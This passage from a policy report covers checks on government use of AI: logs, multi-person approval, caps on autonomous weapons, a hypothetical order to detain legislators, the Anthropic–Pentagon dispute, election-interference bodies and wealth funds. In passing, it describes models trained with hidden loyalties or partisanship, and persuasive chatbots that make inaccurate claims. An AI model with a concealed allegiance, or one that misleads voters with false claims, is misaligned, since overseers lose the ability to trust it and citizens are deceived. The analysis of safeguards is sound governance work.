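Most of the other proposed limits apply to the people who give orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that agencies log everything they do with AI and keep the logs as federal records. AI companies often can't keep these logs themselves because their contracts forbid them to retain government data. The National Archives oversees federal records, but the president can dismiss its head, as President Trump did in February 2025. It would be safer for the courts or GAO to hold a second copy of the logs. Forethought also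 wants software to flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee.

Davidson and colleagues would require several senior officials to approve the most dangerous orders, possibly with a veto for judges. The AI system would check for these approvals before acting, and a court could hold one of the digital keys it needs. The approvers need the authority to refuse, unlike the two people who must work together to carry out an American nuclear launch. Those two only confirm that the order is genuine, and neither can overrule the president.

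A cap on autonomous force would limit how many armed machines one person could command. In the United States, only a Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Congress could put a cap in the defence bill it has to pass every year, and its armed services committees could withhold money from units that broke it. Forethought also suggests software that stops weapons from working in certain places, which could include the country's own cities. Davidson and colleagues add that militaries should use AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not spread through an entire army.

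GAO could audit how agencies use AI if it had more staff and better access to secret programmes. Judges and legislators would need AI tools, because clerks who read one file at a time can't supervise an agency that makes a million decisions a day. The courts and Congress should buy and run these tools themselves, because they couldn't check the executive independently if they relied on its AI.

### An order to keep legislators from voting

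Suppose a president has declared a state of emergency, and parliament will vote to end it the next morning. That night, although the constitution forbids it, he orders the interior ministry's AI system to locate 40 opposition members by their phones and send two police robots to each home to keep them there until after the vote.

| Limit | How it could stop the order | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
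| Law-following AI | The system recognises that detaining members is illegal and refuses | The president feeds it false reports that the members are planning an attack |
| Approval by several people | The police chief or a judge refuses to sign | The president appointed every approver, or the system has an emergency override |
| Cap of 20 robots per commander | One commander can't send the 80 robots the plan needs | Four commanders cooperate, or 20 robots are enough to block the chamber's doors |
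| Logs with automatic alerts | A judge and the opposition leader learn of the order within minutes | The alert goes only to the ministry |
| Audit by the legislature | Officials hesitate because auditors will find the order later | The audit starts months after the vote |
| AI tools for courts and parliament | A judge gets a summary of the logs and blocks the order before midnight | The ministry ignores the judge |

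The false reports are probably the most serious weakness, because Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than human officials and to be easier to fool. A police officer sent to an elderly legislator's flat can see that she isn't assembling a bomb. Checking with a second person who has independent information would help more than better legal reasoning. Some of the limits also support each other. Judges today depend on officials to carry out their orders, but a law-following system that received the judge's order would recall the robots itself, even if the ministry objected. A president who expected that would try to cut the court off from the system, so the connection between them needs as much protection as the robots.

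### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has few of these limits in law, and in 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to impose two by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Department of War (the Pentagon) had used a special government version since March 2025. The terms of use always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

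In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human involvement, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He said that military decisions belonged to the department and offered to help it move to another supplier.

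The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but objected to a company having a say in the matter, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had once proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In his view, the department would be relying in wartime on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company that might disable or alter it.

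On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against foreign saboteurs, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. His threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal supply chain risk designations under two different laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

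Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't see it, change it or switch it off. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but said it could not ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

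The other designation stayed in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael pointed this out in a post a week later. In April the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

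The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the two laws differ. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her objection that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming "a national security threat".

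The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions on government use. Katsas relied on Anthropic being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only on paper and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She attributed some refusals at the Centers for Disease Control to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the time.

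In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover practically every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon systems and contract work, but Lin's ruling protects its other business.

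### Whether a company should be a check on the state

The Pentagon is right that nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can refuse a surveillance contract on principle can also refuse to help a government it dislikes, and if it can train a model to have scruples, it can also train one to have a hidden loyalty. Companies are also a weak check on the government's use of AI. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department.

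But a developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and its contract with the government is one of the few limits that the government can't rewrite alone. The developer's employees can set limits too. Forethought suggests that AI researchers individually pledge not to support certain uses, following the example of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. AI researchers are scarce and well paid, so their employers would have to listen.

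It would probably be best for companies to be free to refuse a sale and explain why, while Congress sets limits that bind every supplier. Without those limits, the government can buy from whichever company imposes the fewest restrictions. The appeals court's reasoning makes such a law more urgent. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a weapon system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A law-following model is meant to fail to engage when the order is illegal, so a secretary could call its developer a supply chain risk too. Congress could prevent this by saying that refusals required by law don't count as manipulation.

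### How likely a coup is

Many people will find these scenarios far-fetched. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Their scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when they wrote, and most also require armies that have widely replaced soldiers with machines. They think the risk of extreme harm is significant if nobody acts, but that good safeguards could make it very low. Forethought's article rates irresponsible government use of AI as about as dangerous as AI that pursues its own aims. These are informed judgments, but there is no record of AI-enabled coups to check them against.

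Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that a democracy automates much of its military without good safeguards, a 10% chance that a leader then tries to seize power, and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds. The overall risk is 2%. Safeguards that halved both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success would reduce it to 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues put some weight on reducing temptation, because they think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. They concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards first, though this would take time and alert other people. There is a case for logs and law-following agents even without the risk of a coup, since the prison warden could do harm in a healthy democracy.

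A stronger objection is that requiring several approvals would slow military defence. A missile may arrive in minutes, and a drone that needs three signatures may not fire in time. The Cambridge workshop's report warns that a weapon which wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target endangers the soldiers relying on it. But a government rarely needs to detain legislators or read a million citizens' messages that quickly. It could keep the slow approvals for force and surveillance at home and let commanders defend against incoming missiles under rules agreed beforehand. Emergencies at home would be harder to handle, because a leader may claim to be protecting the country from its enemies, as Yoon did when he declared martial law.

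Legislatures may also lack the expertise to supervise the government's use of AI. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Forethought wants to bring it back. AI could make supervision easier in one respect, because an AI agent leaves a record of its steps that another AI can search, while an official's reasons often go unrecorded, but auditors would still need to know what to look for.

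### Secrecy and the lessons of the 1970s

Much of the government's riskiest use of AI will be secret, and the United States has half a century of experience supervising secret work. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the NSA had collected millions of Americans' telegrams, that the CIA had opened their mail, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a special court to approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes inside the country.

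These reforms gave a few outsiders access to secrets and made it a crime for officials to wiretap at will. The court has restrained the government much less than its critics wanted. It hears mostly from the government, and by the end of 2012 it had refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that the judges often require changes before approving an application, and over three months in 2013 about a quarter of applications changed substantially.

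The system failed badly after September 2001, when President George W. Bush let the NSA bypass the surveillance court. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of the programme, and Bush changed it. Their threat restrained him where the statute had not, and a government that replaced such officials with obedient AI systems would lose that check. From 2006 the court itself secretly approved the collection of almost all Americans' phone records. The public found out only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the collection. Congress ended it that year and let outside lawyers argue before the surveillance court in important cases.

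Logs have exposed government abuses better than closed hearings have. A ruling released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a surveillance database, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers found the abuses by reviewing searches that the system had recorded. But a review after the fact would come too late to help legislators who had been confined to their homes.

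## State bodies that guard elections against manipulation

Voters can remove a government that abuses AI, but only if elections stay fair. AI makes it cheaper to manipulate voters online, and several democracies have bodies that watch for this. These bodies must judge political speech during campaigns, when a mistake does the most harm. France has an office that detects foreign online manipulation and reports it publicly. Romania's Constitutional Court went much further in December 2024, cancelling a presidential election two days before the runoff.

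### What VIGINUM may investigate

VIGINUM, the French service that detects foreign digital interference, dates from July 2021. It is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister. The decree that created VIGINUM defines foreign digital interference narrowly, in a passage that a witness quoted to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. An operation must meet four criteria:

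1. A foreign state or other foreign entity is involved.
2. The operation spreads its claims deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means.
3. The claims are plainly false or misleading.
4. They could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

Most political lies fail at least one of these criteria. If a French party used 10,000 fake accounts to spread a false story about a rival, the case would fall outside VIGINUM's remit because it lacks the foreign involvement that the first criterion requires. If a foreign newspaper printed the same story once, the case would fail the second. VIGINUM says foreign involvement can be indirect, so a French influencer paid by a foreign agency through a middleman might count.

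VIGINUM, the French office that looks for manipulation, cannot take content down, but a 2018 law lets a judge order platforms to stop the spread of false claims in the three months before a national election. This separation is sensible because VIGINUM cannot silence anyone it wrongly suspects.

### From suspicion to published report

VIGINUM says in a booklet that it works only from public sources. Analysts look for signs that accounts or websites are coordinated, such as identical posts or shared servers, and then try to trace who runs them. This involves collecting posts by ordinary French people too. In December 2021, after the data protection regulator had given its opinion, a second decree authorised VIGINUM to process personal data automatically, according to Confrontations Europe (2024).

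One of VIGINUM's best-known cases is Portal Kombat, a network of at least 193 websites that it exposed in February 2024. The sites looked alike and shared technical features. They mostly relayed material from Russian officials, news agencies and pro-Russian accounts to readers in other countries. The shared design and automated copying were evidence of coordination that outsiders could check.

VIGINUM publishes technical reports, but ministers decide whether to accuse a foreign government. During national elections, it also assists the authorities that oversee the vote. VIGINUM's four criteria define what it looks for, but not when it should warn voters. Deciding when to warn them is harder, because issuing or withholding a warning a week before the vote could change the result.

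An ethics and scientific committee follows VIGINUM's work, but it is part of the SGDSN, VIGINUM's parent body. Parliament is more independent. In April 2026, two committees questioned the heads of the SGDSN and VIGINUM in a closed session about election interference, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). The next month, VIGINUM's deputy head answered questions in a session open to the press, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026). Hearings are useful, but none of these overseers decides what VIGINUM publishes during a campaign.

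### A European hub

EU ministers launched the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, a newer and more loosely structured organization, on February 24, 2026. It connects national bodies like VIGINUM so that they can quickly share what they find. Its first-year priorities include tools for resilient elections and an EU blueprint for countering foreign manipulation, according to BCSDN's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience officially launched*.

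The European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience* describes the centre as a framework for exchange and coordination, with no power to investigate a manipulation campaign or give orders to an online platform. All 27 EU member states take part, along with the European Parliament, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. By November 2026 the centre had held regular meetings of national contact points and two training sessions. Its platform for researchers, journalists and civil society was still in a pilot phase, with applications open until January 17, 2027.

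Participation in the centre is voluntary, so a government that benefits from manipulation can share nothing. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *A true whole-of-society approach, strengthened coordination and human rights and media freedom* (2026) asks governments to be more active and to build the centre around free expression and media freedom. It is too early to judge whether the centre has helped any country protect an election.

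### Romania cancels an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European, came second. She beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by only 2,740 votes, according to *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026).

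The next day President Klaus Iohannis's office said that no state institution had warned him of foreign interference (Dumitrescu 2026, *România, la doi ani de la anularea prezidențialelor*). The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and on December 2 confirmed the result. Two days later Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On December 6 the court unanimously annulled the whole election, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

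The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, a supporter who had given $381,000 to TikTok users promoting Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. They compared the online campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Moscow had ordered it. Ciolacu nevertheless said that Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the result, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Later that month the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns, apparently without meaning to help Georgescu.

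*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. The court found that Georgescu's supporters had exploited platform algorithms and used AI without transparency, that his campaign material lacked the labels election law requires, and that platforms had given him preferential treatment. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the notes. The undeclared money was probably the court's strongest ground, because it concerned a specific legal duty and could leave a paper trail.

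The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out general standards for annulling elections in January 2025 without judging the Romanian case. According to its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), a court does not have to prove that violations changed the result, since that would often be impossible. But it must identify the violations and the evidence, and explain why the violations may have changed the result. It must not rely on classified intelligence alone. The commission also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment.

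By that standard the Romanian ruling looks weak. Georgescu led the third-placed candidate by about 350,000 votes, and the court did not estimate how many votes the online campaign had won him. The public could read the intelligence services' conclusions in the declassified notes, but could not test most of the evidence behind them. Nobody could appeal the ruling, as the rights group APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission* points out. The court's defenders can reply that it had days to decide, and that removing a president after a tainted victory would have been far harder than repeating the vote.

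### What the annulment did to trust

Election authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. The annulment kept him out of office but did not shrink the movement behind him. George Simion, a nationalist whom Georgescu supported, won 41% in the first round in May 2025, more than the 36.8% the two had won combined in 2024. Simion lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by about 46% to 54%.

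Dan promised a full report on what had happened, but by December 3, 2026, he had missed, changed or dropped at least six deadlines for it. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) describes a country split between those who believe the court stopped a foreign-backed extremist takeover and those who believe state institutions overruled the voters. The newspaper also reports that trust in institutions has eroded since then. Romanians had other reasons for distrust, so nobody can say how much of this the annulment caused.

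Georgescu is now on trial. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to plan violence after the annulment, which he denies, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would show who ran the TikTok campaign or whether it was innocent.

Both finalists condemned the ruling, including Lasconi, who had a good chance of becoming president. This suggests that the damage was not only partisan. A public warning before November 24 about the accounts and the money might have let voters discount the campaign, and let election officials investigate its funding while there was time. A VIGINUM report from February 2025 explained how the TikTok campaign had worked and how someone could repeat it in France.

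### How far chatbots change opinions

Romania's court mentioned AI, but the released notes mostly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers. The best evidence on AI persuasion concerns conversations with chatbots rather than these tactics.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments, in which 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

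The researchers also improved a small open model by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model was then as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A foreign agency could do the same on its own computers, where no frontier developer's safeguards would apply.

Elections are harder to influence than opinions on single policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot moved people two to three points on a 100-point scale, and puts the effect of political advertising on votes at under one point. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*,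 Nature Asia, 2025).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000. AI was more persuasive than every group. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, so it seems to persuade by supplying more claims. People could hardly tell the accurate claims from the false ones.

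| Experiment | People | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, 2024–25 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month |
| Harris or Trump, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| AI against expert persuaders, 2025–26 | 2,782 in the follow-up on attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
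| Signing real petitions, 2026 | 14,779 across two studies | 12.8 and 19.7 points more likely to sign | None reported |

The petition figures come from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The methods that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its own supporters to vote than to convert opponents. A watchdog would find it harder to object to this, since parties have always urged their supporters to vote.

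### From experiments to votes

None of these experiments measured votes, and the researchers paid people to take part. A real campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot for ten minutes, and most people avoid spending that long on politics.

In Romania's first round, about 9.2 million people cast valid votes. If a campaign had persuaded 5% of them, or 460,000 people, to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those had changed their vote as a result, about 14,000 votes would have changed. That could easily have reversed the 2,740-vote gap between Lasconi and Ciolacu, but it would explain only a small part of Georgescu's lead over third place. AI persuasion is therefore a danger in very close elections but a poor explanation for a large surprise. Because the effects fade, conversations in the last week before the vote matter most, and a watchdog has the least time to investigate those.

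### Wrong answers about how to vote

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Election rules and polling places change, so a model trained on older web pages may give an outdated deadline or address.

If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling place, the voter may lose their vote, whereas a persuasive argument only makes them more likely to vote differently. Such errors would fall outside the remit of VIGINUM, France's agency against foreign digital interference, because they are neither deliberate nor part of a foreign operation. An electoral commission could deal with them by publishing deadlines and polling places in a format chatbots can read, testing the main chatbots every week, and naming those that give wrong answers. This would be cheap and would not require judging political opinions.

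### Labels and origin records

A content label shows readers that AI made or altered something, and an origin record lets software check this. The most widely used standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to an image or video. The record lists the tool used to make the file and any later edits. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the file and record no longer match.

These origin records seldom survive reposting, because many platforms discard them when processing an upload and screenshots don't capture them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with an origin record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in its test. Watermarks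 hidden in the image survive copying better, but a determined person can often remove them or use an open model that adds none.

Labels that reach readers may have little effect. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read messages about public policy. Most of those who saw a label saying AI wrote the message believed the label, but it did not make the message less persuasive. Labels may be more useful for a faked video of a candidate, where the question is whether an event happened. Origin records help least against chatbots, because plain text loses any attached record when someone copies it.

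Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. A separate regulation has required political advertisements since October 2025 to carry labels that include who paid for them. Google and Meta responded by no longer carrying political advertising in the EU, so some of it may move to influencers, whose undeclared payments are harder to spot.

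### Free speech and partisan watchdogs

Many people object to any state office that decides which political claims are false. Campaigns consist largely of exaggerations and disputed predictions, and officials may mistake an unpopular opinion for a foreign operation. VIGINUM's supporters can answer that it looks mainly for fake accounts and automation, and that a false claim alone is never enough for it to act. VIGINUM does have to judge truth, because its remit covers only plainly false claims, but dropping that requirement would extend the remit to true stories that foreign accounts promote. The supporters' answer is convincing as long as VIGINUM only publishes findings, but it would be much weaker if the office could also order content removed.

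Partisanship is a more serious risk. If VIGINUM found foreign bots supporting the prime minister's main rival a week before an election, publishing the finding could cost the rival votes, even if the rival knew nothing about the bots. If the bots supported the prime minister instead, officials might find reasons to delay publication. Because VIGINUM is part of the government, people could reasonably suspect it of favoring the prime minister in either case, even if its staff were honest. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security created a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 and suspended it after three weeks, amid accusations that it would police speech.

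In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether to warn the public about election interference, and does so only if the interference threatens a free and fair election. The panel made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections, and critics later said its threshold was too high. A panel that included judges and people chosen by the opposition would be more credible. It should publish the evidence with any warning, state whether anything links any candidate to the interference, and after the election list the cases it did not announce.

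### Whether the fear is exaggerated

David Rand, who worked on both of the large 2025 studies, told 404 Media that political scientists have long found it hard to change people's votes (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*). Sceptics can add that how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that voters also hear from the other side. Exaggerated warnings also do harm, because a losing candidate can blame bots, and voters who believe that everything is fake may stop believing accurate reports.

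The sceptics are probably right about most elections so far, but getting voters' attention may become easier. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a developer that quietly favoured one party would already have an audience. VIGINUM could not investigate, because no foreign state would be involved. Testing chatbots for hidden partisanship, which AISI or CAISI could do, would be a better defence.

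The evidence supports measures that have few downsides if the threat turns out to be small, such as correcting voting information, enforcing rules on campaign money and publishing what investigators find, but not cancelling an election because a campaign did unexpectedly well online. Norway's constitution sets a much stricter test, under which two-thirds of parliament can order a new election only if something extraordinary has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. A similar rule elsewhere would leave some manipulation without a remedy, but it would prevent a court from overturning a result merely because voters might have been misled.

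## Public funds and incomes when AI replaces work

Governments have had reason to look after their citizens because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could neglect schools and hospitals without becoming poorer. A public fund or a guaranteed income would give citizens a share of AI's profits that doesn't depend on anyone needing their labour.

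Changes in the value of labour have shifted power before. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) retell Acemoglu and Robinson's example of the Black Death, which killed 30% to 50% of Europe's people in the 1300s and raised wages by making workers scarce. This weakened feudalism in western Europe, but in eastern Europe lords capped wages and serfdom grew stronger. AI that replaced workers would have the opposite effect to the plague by making labour plentiful. But scarcity alone did not free the eastern serfs, so institutions may also affect how much power workers lose.

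### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future state funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets more of its income from a resource such as oil than from taxing its people. Many such countries have worse governments than their wealth would suggest, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. In Drago and Laine's example, parents will still want human teachers, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, but a state funded by AI would lack that reason because AI won't run out.

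The two authors suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The authors would take a shift towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is one of the world's strongest democracies, so this share alone is a poor predictor.

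Research on the oil "curse" suggests that oil can weaken democracy, but not in every country or period. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began around 1980, after governments had taken over foreign oil companies and started keeping the profits. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

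These findings suggest that oil money helps unaccountable rulers stay in power more than it corrupts established democracies. That is mildly reassuring, but Norway still needed its workers after it found oil, so its experience does not show what happens to a democracy that hardly needs workers.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel to an economy in which AI does most of the work. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, and citizens receive generous benefits but have little political power. Eibl and Hertog attribute such generosity in autocracies to rulers' fear of revolt, which led rulers facing a credible threat, as in Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine, who cite this research, doubt that the same pressure would work with advanced AI, because a ruler with cheap drones and constant surveillance would have little to fear. If they are right, citizens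 need to secure their share while they still have bargaining power.

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least 25% of royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals into the fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. However, the legislature can spend the fund's earnings by a simple majority. The governor appoints the six trustees of the state corporation that manages the fund.

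The first dividend plan would have paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down, and every eligible resident, including children, now gets the same amount, as *Alaska Permanent Fund* explains. By 2024 the state had paid out $31.3 billion, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

An Alaska statute sets a formula for the Permanent Fund dividend, based on the fund's average income over five years. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and the dividend fell to $1,022 from $2,072 the year before. Three current and former legislators sued. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula was not binding, because the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending. The legislature has chosen the amount ever since. The dividend reached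 $3,284 in 2022, but the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Stone, 2025).

The 2026 dispute over Alaska's dividend was typical. A House committee proposed paying each resident about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that three minority Republicans helped the majority reduce the payment. Senator Bert Stedman wanted to spend any extra money on repairing state buildings, because schools were "literally falling apart". Residents eventually got $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

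Alaska's Permanent Fund has grown to $91.9 billion, about $124,000 per resident. It sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2025 dividend cost a little over $600 million, about a sixth of the $3.8 billion. The rest pays for services that might otherwise require an income tax or a sales tax. But KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports that economists liken cutting the dividend to a regressive tax, since $1,000 matters most to the poorest people.

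Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend as governor, hoped it would give Alaskans a reason to defend the fund. The dividend did protect the principal, but the payment itself was less secure, even though 83% of voters in a 1999 advisory ballot opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins now wants to amend the constitutional clause. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that merging the fund's accounts without guaranteeing the dividend would protect the government's revenue but not families. Alaska's history supports his argument, though a guaranteed dividend could force cuts to schools when oil prices fall.

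The dividend does not seem to have made Alaskans stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the payments began. The share of people with jobs did not change noticeably, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spend the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any drop in how much people want to work. However, Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, using data on individuals, found that the dividend reduced the hours people worked.

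A payment big enough to live on might have a larger effect on how much people work. In an American experiment that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group that got $50 a month, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. The lost work is a drawback today, but it would matter less if AI could do it.

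### Norway's different choice

Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds $2.1 trillion and now contributes more to the national budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. The money helps pay for the welfare state instead of going directly to citizens. The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate and the central bank manages it, investing only abroad and holding no more than 10% of the voting shares in almost any company. These rules spread the risk and keep politicians from using the fund to run Norwegian businesses.

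Under a 2001 guideline, Norway's government should spend only its fund's expected real return, currently about 3% a year. Parliament can exceed this by an ordinary majority, as it did during the pandemic. The rule has mostly held because the main parties support it. Because Norway relies on this political agreement, and not on constitutional text as Alaska does, a country without such agreement would find Norway's approach hard to copy.

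### What a national fund would need

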